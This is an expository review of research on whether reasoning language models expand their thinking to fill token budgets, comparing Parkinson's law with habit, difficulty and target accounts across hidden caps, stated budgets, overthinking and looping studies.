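# Whether reasoning models consume whatever token budget they are given

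## Token budgets and what it would mean to use them up

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate thinking before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known examples. Sui, Chuang and colleagues (2025) credit the method with significant gains in mathematics and programming in *Stop Overthinking*, a survey of attempts to shorten such thinking. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and it needs another pass of computation for every token it writes. Writing ten times as much text therefore takes roughly ten times as long and costs roughly ten times as much.

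Users and providers therefore set allowances, or token budgets. A reasoning model might write more when its budget is larger, as in Parkinson's law, the saying that work expands to fill the time available. But the length might equally depend on how hard the task is, on habits from training, or on an instruction to write a certain amount.

A model's thinking tokens are the tokens it writes before its final answer. In many open models, a special token called the end-of-thinking marker separates the thinking from the answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including the marker, and the thinking ends when the model generates the marker. The length of the thinking is therefore not fixed in advance, and the same question can produce 800 thinking tokens on one attempt and 1,500 on the next.

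### Kinds of allowance

A hidden cap is a limit in the software that runs the model, which cuts the output off after a set number of tokens, even in mid-sentence. The model isn't told about the cap, so until the cut the run is the same as it would have been without one. The limit often covers thinking and answer together, in which case a run that is still thinking at the cut leaves no proper answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics questions. Under a cap of 256 tokens, 98.6 per cent of the runs with thinking switched on hit the limit, and accuracy was 18.0 per cent. With thinking switched off, accuracy under the same cap was 87.5 per cent.

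A stated budget is a number that the model can read, either in the prompt, as in a request to answer within 2,000 tokens, or in a running countdown. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses both. It puts the number in the prompt and inserts special tokens into the output as each eighth of the budget is used. Anthropic offers a countdown for its Claude models. According to its documentation page *Task budgets*, the countdown covers a whole task, including tool calls and tool results, and is advisory, so Claude may overrun it. A separate setting determines the cap at which output is cut off. The page's sample request pairs a stated budget of 64,000 tokens with a cap of 128,000.

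An effort setting has levels such as low, medium and high, but doesn't specify a number of tokens. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the levels as soft guidance on how readily and how deeply Claude thinks, and mentions that the chosen value is "rendered into the prompt", so in this case the model can read it. Because the level isn't a number of tokens, we can't calculate what share of an allowance the model used.

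In budget forcing, software controls the length of a model's thinking while the model is writing. To shorten the thinking, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker after a set number of tokens, and the model goes on to its answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) tested limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000, with the whole output always capped at 32,000. To lengthen the thinking, the software removes the marker and adds a word such as "Wait". *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) did this up to four times per run.

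Only some of these allowances affect the model's input. A stated budget is in the prompt from the start, and so is an effort level if the provider writes it there. Budget forcing gives the model no number, but it inserts a marker or word into the text the model is continuing, which changes the output from that point on. A hidden cap never enters the text, so within a single run it has no effect on anything before the cut. During training, however, a cap that cuts off many practice runs may lead the model to produce shorter outputs.

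A requested budget may also never reach the model. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive bias in language models, requested ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to models from many providers. The gateway converts the ceiling into an effort level for OpenAI's reasoning models, but its documentation does not cover open models. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model, averaged between 1,074 and 1,617 tokens at every setting they were run at, including zero. The study therefore relied on the token count reported with each response rather than the requested ceiling. It is unclear whether any budget reached the two models, so these results do not show that they ignore budgets.

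### Parkinson's claim as a prediction

Parkinson's essay *Parkinson's Law* (1955), published in *The Economist*, opens with the remark that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion". His example is a lady of leisure who spends a whole day on a postcard that would take a busy man three minutes. Only the opening remark is relevant to token budgets, because the law he went on to announce is about the growth of bureaucracies. According to this law, the number of officials grows by about 5 to 6.5 per cent a year however much work there is, because officials want subordinates and make work for each other.

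The remark makes two predictions about reasoning models. With the task held fixed, the number of tokens used rises with the budget, and it stays close to the budget at each level. If a model writes 3,900 tokens whether its budget is 4,000 or 40,000, its closeness to the smaller budget is a coincidence. A model whose output rises from 1,000 tokens to 1,200 over the same range does respond to its budget, but it falls far short of using it up.

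The postcard example also depends on the lady knowing that she has all day. A budget that the model cannot read cannot cause this kind of expansion, whatever the token totals are.

### Measures

Write T for the tokens used and B for the tokens allowed. Budget utilization is the share of the allowance used:

U = T / B

Budget adherence is how closely the output keeps to a budget that the model was told. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) puts a number on it with an adherence error, which is positive when the model overshoots:

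A = (T − B) / B

Budget response is the percentage change in tokens used for each one per cent change in the budget, with the task held fixed. Between two budgets B₁ and B₂, with average use T₁ and T₂, it comes to:

R = ln(T₂ / T₁) / ln(B₂ / B₁)

A response of 1 means that doubling the budget doubles the output, and a response of 0 means that changing the budget leaves the output unchanged. At 0.5, the budget must quadruple for the output to double. Utilization stays constant as the budget grows only if the response is 1, and it falls if the response is lower.

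For a single run, the adherence error is simply U − 1. Averaging this error over several runs can mislead. If half the runs use 50 per cent of the budget and half use 150 per cent, the average error is zero although no run came near the budget. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the share of runs that finish within the budget and, separately, the utilization of those runs.

A utilization figure also means little unless we know whether the budget was included in the model's input. Six models in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) had up to 256,000 tokens available and used an average of between 4,844 and 18,099, or about 2 to 7 per cent. But if only the serving software enforced the limit, as is usual with settings of this kind, the models could not have adjusted to it, and their low usage is not evidence against Parkinson's law either.

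### Rival predictions

Besides Parkinson's law, three other accounts could explain how much a model writes. Under the fixed-habit account, the model writes a typical length learned in training, whatever its budget. Under the difficulty account, length depends on what the task needs. Under the target account, the model treats a number in its prompt as an instruction about how much to write and follows it. The table shows what each account predicts when the model can read its budget.

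| Account | Budget response | Utilization as the budget grows | Adherence | If the task gets harder and the budget stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson | Near 1, even far above what the task needs | Stays high | Close | Little change, since the budget is already full |
| Fixed habit | Near 0 | Falls in proportion | Overshoots small budgets, undershoots large ones | Little change |
| Difficulty | Near 0 | Falls in proportion | Overshoots small budgets, undershoots large ones | Use rises |
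| Target | Near 1 if the prompt sets a target | Stays near 100 per cent | Close | Little change |

If a model's thinking length depends on either habit or the difficulty of the task, changing the budget should have the same effect, so telling the two explanations apart requires varying the task. Even then, they can be hard to distinguish. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes one finding that thinking grows with the complexity of a problem but shrinks on the hardest ones, although plenty of budget remains. It describes another finding that length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than how much computation it requires. If that is right, some of the apparent response to difficulty is habit.

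Parkinson's account and the target account are harder to tell apart, because both predict a full budget. Training can directly produce compliance with a target. Wen and colleagues use a reward with a length term that peaks when the output exactly equals the budget. A run loses a quarter of that term if it uses half the budget, and all of it if it overshoots by a quarter. Their earlier training examples pair each answer with a budget equal to its length rounded up to the next multiple of 50 tokens. They chose this to teach the model to stop when done and not pad, but it also means that every budget in those examples is within 50 tokens of what the answer needed. A model trained this way ought to fill its budget, so full use would show that the training worked rather than that thinking expands by itself.

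"Think for 2,000 tokens" sets a target, whereas "Use at most 2,000 tokens" sets a ceiling, which a model can comply with by writing any smaller amount. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes its thinking budget as a maximum that Claude might not use up, especially above 32,000 tokens. A model that complies with ceilings will shorten its thinking under tight budgets, but raising the budget beyond what it would have written anyway will not lengthen its thinking. On Parkinson's account, token use keeps rising past that point, so generous budgets are the most informative.

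*Inference for Reasoning Models* gives a small example from GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B used 433 thinking tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. The adherence errors were +69 and −28 per cent, and the budget response was 0.38. The paper interprets this as convergence on a length that the problem determines, which seems broadly right, though the request evidently had some effect. In the runs of Nie and colleagues, the same model on the same benchmark averaged 744 tokens, answer included, under a hidden cap of 2,048. The two set-ups differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that asking for 1,024 tokens changed almost nothing and that asking for 256 shortened the thinking somewhat. That pattern is consistent with a ceiling that the model only partly observes, but not with Parkinson's law.

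### Overthinking is a different matter

Overthinking means writing more thinking tokens that do not improve the answer. Sui and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1 spending 42 seconds on whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, and illustrate how a model can reach the correct answer early and then keep thinking. Hu and colleagues describe the dominant pattern at the checking stage as a failure to stop, in which the model redundantly verifies an answer that is already correct.

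The definition of overthinking compares the tokens a model writes with their effect on the answer. It does not consider the size of the budget, so a model can overthink without using its budget up. Sui and colleagues note that some models, especially smaller ones, can write thousands of tokens when asked to add two and three. Nearly all of those tokens are wasted, but 3,000 tokens would be under 5 per cent of a 64,000-token budget.

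A model can also fill its budget without overthinking. Zavidnyi and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-4B, another small Alibaba model, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Under a cap of 8,000 tokens, 95 per cent of the runs hit the cap, so utilization was close to complete, but accuracy was only 9.2 per cent. Accuracy rose to 78.8 per cent under a cap of 64,000, so the smaller cap had cut off useful thinking. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, about 96 per cent of the same model's runs hit a cap of 4,000. Making the model answer at that point raised accuracy by 56 percentage points, compared with 9 points on AIME at the same cap, which suggests that the model could already have answered many of the science questions. Utilization was almost the same on both benchmarks, so it could not have been used to detect this difference.

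If a model's output grows with its budget, the extra tokens also aren't necessarily wasted. A model given twice the budget might write twice as much and give better answers as a result. Testing this requires measuring accuracy as well as length.

### How truncation imitates a response

The most common error is to raise a hidden cap, see the average length go up, and conclude that the model expanded its thinking to use the extra tokens. Suppose five runs would take 500, 800, 1,500, 6,000 and 20,000 tokens without a cap, and the software applies four caps in turn.

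| Hidden cap | Tokens recorded in the five runs | Mean | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500; 800; 1,000; 1,000; 1,000 | 860 | 86% |
| 4,000 | 500; 800; 1,500; 4,000; 4,000 | 2,160 | 54% |
| 16,000 | 500; 800; 1,500; 6,000; 16,000 | 4,960 | 31% |
| 32,000 | 500; 800; 1,500; 6,000; 20,000 | 5,760 | 18% |

From the smallest cap to the largest, the mean rises almost sevenfold, which gives an apparent budget response of ln(5,760 / 860) / ln(32), or about 0.55. But each run's full length was fixed from the start, and the higher caps only cut off less of it.

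In general, if L is the natural length of a run and B the cap, the software records the smaller of the two, and the average is

mean tokens used = E[min(L, B)]

which can only rise or stay level as B grows. The speed of the rise depends on how many runs the cap is still cutting. Nie and colleagues call the share of runs with L greater than B the truncation rate. A slightly higher cap lengthens exactly those runs and no others, and a little calculus then gives the apparent response at any one cap:

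apparent response = truncation rate / utilization

In the example, a cap of 16,000 tokens cuts off one run in five and utilization is 31 per cent, so the apparent response is 0.20 / 0.31, or about 0.65. A cap above 20,000 tokens cuts off no runs, so the apparent response is zero.

Real data show the same pattern. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, Nie and colleagues recorded averages of 255 tokens under a cap of 256, 460 under 512 and 744 under 2,048. The apparent response is 0.85 over the first step and 0.35 over the next, while utilization falls from nearly 100 per cent to 36 per cent. Their decoding method always picks the most probable token, so the output under a larger cap should continue the output under a smaller one, and truncation accounts for the entire rise.

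Excluding the truncated runs does not help. In the example, the mean length of the runs that finish on their own rises from 650 tokens under the smallest cap to 5,760 under the largest, an apparent response of 0.63, which is worse than before. Only short runs can finish under a low cap, so the remaining runs are a biased sample.

The same problem can affect experiments with stated budgets if the software also cuts off the output at the stated number. Wen and colleagues test their models this way, and a plot of length against budget from such a test would mix any reaction to the number with the effect of truncation. They also compare their model with the untrained original under the same limits, so the cap cannot explain a difference in the share of runs that finish on their own. A cleaner design would vary only the stated budget and keep the cap fixed far above the largest one.

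## How long models reason when no budget is stated

To know whether a stated budget changes how much a model writes, we need to know how much it writes without one. The following studies didn't tell models how long to reason, and the only limits were hidden caps. They therefore can't measure how models respond to a budget, but they can show how much length varies for other reasons, mainly the difficulty of the question and the tendencies of the particular model.

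### Long answers to easy questions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* as the first comprehensive study of overthinking. They asked several models for the sum of 2 and 3. On average, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary language models (1,953 per cent more). In one response, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, reached the answer 5 after 39 tokens but continued to 901, solving the problem thirteen times. Some of the later solutions converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals to check the sum.

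They then ran QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on ASDIV (elementary-school word problems), GSM8K and MATH500 (500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5). Another language model split each response into solutions, meaning stretches of text that contain an explicit answer. When a response contained the correct answer anywhere, the first solution had it in more than 92 per cent of cases, and that solution generally took up less than 60 per cent of the tokens. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7 per cent of the response.

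DeepSeek-R1 also wrote more solutions for easier problems, averaging 4.6 per problem on levels 1 and 2 of MATH500 and 3.9 on levels 4 and 5. The study, which made overthinking well known, still found that the total number of tokens rose steadily with difficulty, because each solution to a hard problem was longer.

The pattern persisted in the next generation of models. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on simple questions and found that thinking made them five to twenty times slower with little or no gain in accuracy. Its most useful comparison is of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large Alibaba model, with its thinking switched on and off. On first-grade ASDiv problems, the model wrote 46.5 words with thinking off and 320 with thinking on, and accuracy rose from 97.4 to 100 per cent.

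*THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) introduced DUMB500, a set of 500 even easier questions that people can answer without effort. Models that wrote more were no more accurate on its mathematics questions and scored lower on its chat, programming and writing questions.

Pu and colleagues also estimated how many tokens models could have saved on three harder sets: MATH500, GPQA and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic. For each question, they compared a model's typical answer length with the shortest correct answer any model had produced. The excess averaged 11,248 tokens for QwQ-32B and 4,001 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For eight ordinary models, it ranged from 90 to 1,755. The shortest of many answers is short partly by luck, so these figures overstate what a model could reliably save, but luck can hardly explain such a large gap between the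 two groups.

The same model's answers to the same question also vary widely in length. QwQ-32B's longest and shortest attempts at a question were 13,662 tokens apart on average. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per problem from QwQ-32B-Preview. Among the correct answers to each problem, the longest averaged 2,259 tokens and the shortest 1,051. Because lengths vary this much even when the budget stays the same, an experiment needs many runs per question to show that a difference of a few hundred tokens comes from the budget.

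### A similar multiple on easy and hard problems

In *Think How to Think*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The reasoning model's outputs were about four times as long as the ordinary model's on both GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. Its accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher on GSM8K and 22.4 points higher on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues infer that reasoning models fail to detect how hard a task is and apply the same strategy to every task.

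Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model from Meta, give almost the same multiple.

| Test set | Llama-3.3-70B, mean tokens | DeepSeek-R1, mean tokens | Ratio | Accuracy gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 166 | 845 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 220 | 1,056 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| MATH500 | 553 | 2,704 | 4.9 | 21.0 |

The ratio against the other ordinary model in the study, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, varies more, from 3.3 to 4.6, but it doesn't rise consistently with difficulty either.

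A constant multiple is compatible with length that rises with difficulty. Write S for the length of an ordinary model's answer to a question, and k for the multiple. The reasoning model's length is then

T = k × S

S is larger for harder problems because their solutions have more steps, so T is larger too. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 3.2 times as much on MATH500 as on ASDIV, and Llama, which is not a reasoning model, wrote 3.3 times as much. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote five times as much as Llama on ASDIV. It used almost 700 more tokens per question and scored only 1.5 points higher.

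The multiple is larger on trivial questions. An ordinary model needs only a few tokens to add 2 and 3, while a reasoning model seems to seldom write less than some minimum length, which would explain the factor of 20. With thinking on, Qwen3-235B-A22B averaged 256 words of thinking even on first-grade problems.

The inference that models do not perceive difficulty is too strong. In Liu and colleagues' own results, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote more on harder benchmarks, averaging 1,057 tokens on GSM8K, 2,857 on MATH-500 and 10,570 on AIME 2024. The model did rate difficulty poorly when asked, classifying only 14.9 per cent of GSM8K questions as easy and 16.7 per cent of AIME questions as hard. But the rating prompt supplied an already completed thinking section, so the model had to rate the questions without thinking.

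The ratio of words written with thinking on to words written with thinking off also varies more on some kinds of task than on others. Zhang and colleagues tested date arithmetic at five levels, from simple questions to ones that involve counting thousands of days and handling leap years. Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote 3.7 times as many words with thinking on at the first level and 10.3 times as many at the fifth. On their mathematics problems, the ratio stayed between 5.5 and 8.7.

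### Commercial models and human response times

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison of output lengths, covering 37 combinations of model and effort setting on 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science. For nine OpenAI settings, token use generally rose as the share of correct answers fell. On problems that were rarely solved, token use varied widely and was often very large.

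Du and colleagues kept only problems with an average accuracy between 10 and 90 per cent, and from these they chose the 200 on which the models' token counts differed most. The benchmark therefore exaggerates differences between models and excludes trivial questions, where overthinking would be most obvious. Token counts from commercial services are also sometimes doubtful. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that some services counted the tokens in a summary of the thinking, and that others reported more thinking tokens than total output tokens.

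With these reservations, OckBench gives good evidence that models have their own typical lengths. On the same questions, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens with 84.5 per cent accuracy, and its successor Opus 4.7 averaged 7,481 tokens with 83.0 per cent accuracy. Question difficulty therefore cannot explain the nearly fourfold difference in tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at maximum effort used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 at medium effort for about the same accuracy, though the effort settings explain some of that gap.

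Du and colleagues also report that OpenAI's models write gradually more as problems get harder, while Google's models follow different patterns. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 20,000 tokens on nearly every problem, as a model with a fixed habit would, and Gemini 3 Flash jumped to a limit of about 64,000 on roughly the last quarter of them. This contrast between the families is uncertain because the paper's figures for Flash conflict. A quarter of runs at 64,000 tokens would alone put Flash's average at 16,000, but the paper's leaderboard lists it as 1,615, so the two results must come from different settings.

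*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025) compares how long models think with how long people take on the same problems. Models tended to think longer on problems that took people longer, both within one kind of problem and across different kinds. The published version covers seven tasks. Human response time is a useful measure of difficulty here because it doesn't depend on how often the models fail.

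Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, accept the correlation but dispute what it means. They varied the amount of thinking in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on six of the tasks, and accuracy hardly changed on five. They also found that the model used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as two-digit numbers, although people take longer to add two-digit numbers. They attribute this to training data that pair harder problems with longer worked examples, which leads the model to reproduce a pattern of lengths without using the computation where it is needed.

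The accuracy result shows that much of the thinking was unnecessary, but its length could still track difficulty. The addition result is an exception to the correlation, but the task is probably trivial for the model at either size, so the minimum length would hide any difference. The suggestion about training data is harder to dismiss, because studies of natural lengths cannot distinguish a learned habit of this kind from a response to what each problem needs.

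### What counts as difficult

Whether reasoning length follows difficulty depends on how a study defines difficulty. Chen et al. and Zhang et al. rely on school grades and competition levels, which were set for people. Pu et al. use the models' error rate on a question and find a clear relationship between difficulty and token count. OckBench uses the pass rate, which is the same idea reversed.

Using error rates to measure difficulty has a drawback, because wrong runs tend to be longer than correct ones. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separated the effect of difficulty from that of failure by comparing attempts at the same problem. People spent more time on harder problems, and all five reasoning models used more tokens on them. On the same problem, the models used more tokens when they got it wrong than when they got it right, whereas people spent less time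 when they got it wrong. People seem to give up on problems they can't solve, while the models keep reasoning.

This can make length correlate with difficulty even if difficulty has no direct effect on length. Suppose a model takes 2,000 tokens whenever it succeeds and 6,000 whenever it fails, whatever the question. A question that it answers correctly 90 per cent of the time then averages 2,400 tokens, and one that it answers correctly 20 per cent of the time averages 5,200. The average more than doubles only because the model fails more often on the harder question. This effect probably explains some of the increase in OckBench and in the data of Pu and colleagues, but it can't explain all of it, since length also rises with competition levels and human response times.

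*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports a similar association between length and failure. In its experiments, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was free to stop by itself on 560 problems from AIME and MATH-500, and the longer outputs were less accurate. The paper reports 312 outputs of more than 8,000 tokens. That is surprisingly many, because Liu and colleagues recorded an average of only 2,357 tokens on MATH-500 for what appears to be the same model, under a cap of 8,192. If half of the MATH-500 runs had reached that cap, the average would have been above 4,000. The direction of the association is credible, but the count may reflect something particular to the set-up.

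### Thinking past a correct answer

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) define difficulty as the length of the shortest reasoning that lets the model answer correctly. To find it, they split a finished run at its line breaks and, after each piece, added a short text that makes the model answer immediately. The reasoning is sufficient at the first point where this answer is correct, and everything after that is overthinking.

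On AIME 2025, Qwen3 wrote an average of 372.5 steps but first reached the correct answer after 29.9. On GPQA, it wrote 125.5 steps and first reached the correct answer after 28.9. Measured by the steps needed, the two sets were about equally hard for Qwen3, so the additional steps on AIME were unnecessary, even though most people would call AIME the harder test of reasoning and expect a model to write more on it. This doesn't hold for every model. InternS1, another open model, needed 144.9 steps on AIME and 30.9 on GPQA.

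Caldarella and colleagues distinguish verbose overthinking, in which the final answer remains correct, from harmful overthinking, in which the model reaches a correct answer but ends on a wrong one. A third of Qwen3's AIME runs showed harmful overthinking. If every run had stopped at its first correct answer, accuracy would have been 91.7 per cent instead of 58.3 per cent.

Nobody could achieve this in practice, since finding the first correct point requires the answer key. The method also gives a run hundreds of chances to be right. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that switches between them will often land on the correct one by chance. Caldarella and colleagues reply that in their tests on questions with images, the harmful kind was more common when answers were free-form than when they were multiple-choice (24 per cent against 11), although a lucky hit is less likely with free-form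 answers. This is a fair point, and it makes the AIME figures more persuasive than the GPQA ones, because an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, and a model doesn't always have good reason to settle on a correct provisional answer. The gap between 29.9 and 372.5 steps is best read as an upper limit on the waste.

Zhang and colleagues measured waste by comparing whole runs. On GSM8K, Qwen3-235B-A22B answered 74.8 per cent of questions correctly with thinking off and 91.5 per cent with it on, while its output grew from 118 words to 1,022. They conclude that about 80 per cent of the extra computation produced no measurable gain, because it went to questions the model could already answer. This too can be judged only in hindsight. If a model can't predict which questions it would get wrong without thinking, there is some reason to have it think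 about all of them, but that hardly justifies output nearly nine times as long.

### The hardest problems

Reasoning doesn't always keep getting longer as problems get harder. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) studied two 1.5-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH, and found that they often lengthened their reasoning appropriately when a relatively easy question became slightly harder. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes models writing disproportionately long chains for simple problems and reasoning too little about complex ones.

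The best-known evidence that reasoning models can use fewer tokens as problems get harder comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study that used puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles its length while the rules stay the same. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at first wrote more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write fewer, although they were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

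This counts somewhat against the difficulty account. It is weaker evidence about Parkinson's law, since the models may not have been able to read the limit.

Most of the published replies concern accuracy. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen with the model Claude Opus named as co-author, pointed out that some larger instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, have no solution. It also objected that the Tower of Hanoi test required the model to list every move. At 10 tokens a move, a solution for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. A model therefore has a good reason to break off such a list and describe the pattern instead, which takes fewer tokens.

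A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025), partly supported both sides. Models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the experimenters used only solvable instances. On the Tower of Hanoi they still failed at around eight disks, even when they could work through the moves in stages. Eight disks need only 255 moves, so lack of output space cannot explain those failures.

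The fall in tokens thus appears to be real for these puzzles, but it isn't a general rule. In the date arithmetic of Zhang and colleagues, accuracy with thinking on dropped from 97.6 per cent at the second level to 52.5 at the third and 45.4 at the fifth, while output length rose from 680 words to 2,486 and then 3,336. OckBench also found many very long outputs on problems that models rarely solve. When a problem is beyond a model, the run may end early or go on for a very long time, and we can't predict which from the available studies.

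### Runs that do not stop

Some runs continue until they reach a maximum length that is not stated in the prompt. Liu and colleagues counted loops, which they define as very long outputs that end by repeating the same patterns until they reach that length. In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, loops made up 2.0 per cent of all runs on GSM8K and 10.4 per cent on MATH. On MATH, 59.5 per cent of the wrong answers ended in a loop, compared with 1.9 per cent of the correct ones.

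The decoding method may have contributed. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Once a passage has appeared several times, another repetition can become the most probable continuation, and greedy decoding has no randomness to break the cycle. Alibaba advises against greedy decoding for this reason in its usage notes for Qwen3. Loops may be less common with the sampling most services use.

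Even a modest number of loops can greatly increase average length. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, the 10.4 per cent of runs that loop contribute about 850 tokens to the MATH average of 2,857. If the cap were doubled, every loop continued to the new limit and no other run changed, the average would rise to about 3,700. The apparent budget response would be 0.38, although all the extra tokens would come from runs that had stopped making progress.

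Models can also reason at great length about questions that have no answer. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking*, removed necessary information from mathematics problems. Reasoning models wrote far more on these questions than on the originals. Non-reasoning models wrote much less and were better at pointing out that something was missing. The reasoning models often mentioned the gap early in their thinking but kept returning to the question. Such questions aren't difficult by most definitions, since the right response is one sentence long. The thinking has no natural end because the models never reach an answer they can confirm, which is normally when they would stop.

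On OckBench, Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, averaged an extreme 116,200 tokens per problem and answered 21.5 per cent correctly. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 26,200 and answered 67.5 per cent correctly. Du and colleagues also used greedy decoding, so loops may account for part of the smaller model's total, although we can't tell from an average how many runs ended in a loop.

A run of more than 100,000 tokens with a poor result does not prove that reasoning models consume whatever budget they are given, because the model may be stuck in a loop. A looping run continues until it reaches the cap, whether that is 8,000 tokens or 80,000. If Parkinson's law held, a larger budget would also lengthen ordinary successful runs that would otherwise have stopped. In the data of Liu and colleagues, 98 per cent of the GSM8K runs did not end in a loop, and the average output was about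 13 per cent of the cap. Raising the stated budget while leaving the hidden cap unchanged would distinguish looping from Parkinson's law, because a looping run would still end at the hidden cap.

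## Experiments that tell the model how many tokens it may use

The most direct test of Parkinson's law is to give a model the same problems several times, changing only the token budget stated in the prompt and including budgets well above what the model would write anyway.

### DeepSeek-R1 and requests for up to 32,000 tokens

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 the 2024 AIME problems with prompts that stated a budget of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. These prompts asked the model to think for around that number of tokens, to finish within 100 tokens of it, and to take the budget very seriously and keep track of it. For comparison, another prompt told the model to solve the problem and mentioned no budget.

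R1 wrote about 8,000 tokens whatever number the prompt contained. The average length rose by about 20 per cent between the budgets of 1,000 and 2,000, and by only 5 per cent between 2,000 and 32,000. The budget responses are therefore

ln(1.20) / ln(2) ≈ 0.26

ln(1.05) / ln(16) ≈ 0.02

A model that used its whole budget would have doubled its output over the first step and written 16 times as much over the second. At a response of 0.02, doubling the budget makes the output little more than 1 per cent longer.

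R1 used about 800 per cent of the smallest budget and about 25 per cent of the largest. It used close to 100 per cent of the 8,000-token budget, so an experiment with that budget alone would have suggested that R1 matches its token use to the budget almost exactly.

R1 used far fewer than 32,000 tokens when asked for that many, which counts against both the target account and Parkinson's law for this model. Marjanović and colleagues saw the same pattern with two other prompts, one that set a ceiling ("less than" the given number) and one that set a rough target. Accuracy was unrelated to the budget, as we would expect if the thinking hardly changed.

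With only 30 problems, a rise as small as 5 per cent, or about 400 tokens at this length, could easily be due to chance. Even the 20 per cent rise is uncertain.

Marjanović and colleagues don't find the result very surprising, because R1's training rewarded correct answers in the right format regardless of whether the model kept to a budget. They found only one run in which the model mentioned the budget in its thinking. In that run, the prompt asked for 16,000 tokens, and the model gave the limit as a reason to look for another approach.

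### Later tests on open models

The experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* used much easier problems and much smaller budgets. It ran two Qwen3 models on GSM8K at three budgets, with five random seeds.

| Model | Budget raised | Mean thinking tokens | Budget response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 to 512 | 433 to 667 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 to 1,024 | 667 to 735 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 to 512 | 397 to 479 | 0.27 |
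| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 to 1,024 | 479 to 565 | 0.24 |

Qwen3-8B's results fit the partly obeyed ceiling described earlier. It exceeded its budget on 82.5 per cent of problems when given 256 tokens and on 15.7 per cent when given 1,024, and most of its increase came with the first doubling of the budget.

The larger model's behaviour is harder to explain. With a budget of 512 tokens, it used less than its allowance on average, yet it wrote 18 per cent more when the budget doubled. Some of the increase may come from harder problems, for which 512 tokens was still tight. The budgets stop at 1,024, so we can't tell whether the length would have kept rising. Accuracy showed no upward trend with the extra thinking, staying between 89.3 and 92.0 per cent for the smaller model and between 94.0 and 97.3 per cent for the larger.

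*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of programming tasks, with and without a request in the prompt to use no more than 8,000 thinking tokens. The actual limit, which the prompt didn't mention, was 32,000 in both conditions, so truncation cannot explain any difference between them. With the request, the share of runs that exceeded 8,000 thinking tokens fell substantially for only one model, OLMo3-7B, from 36 to 22 per cent. The share changed much less for most of the other models, and it rose for NVIDIA's OpenReason-7B.

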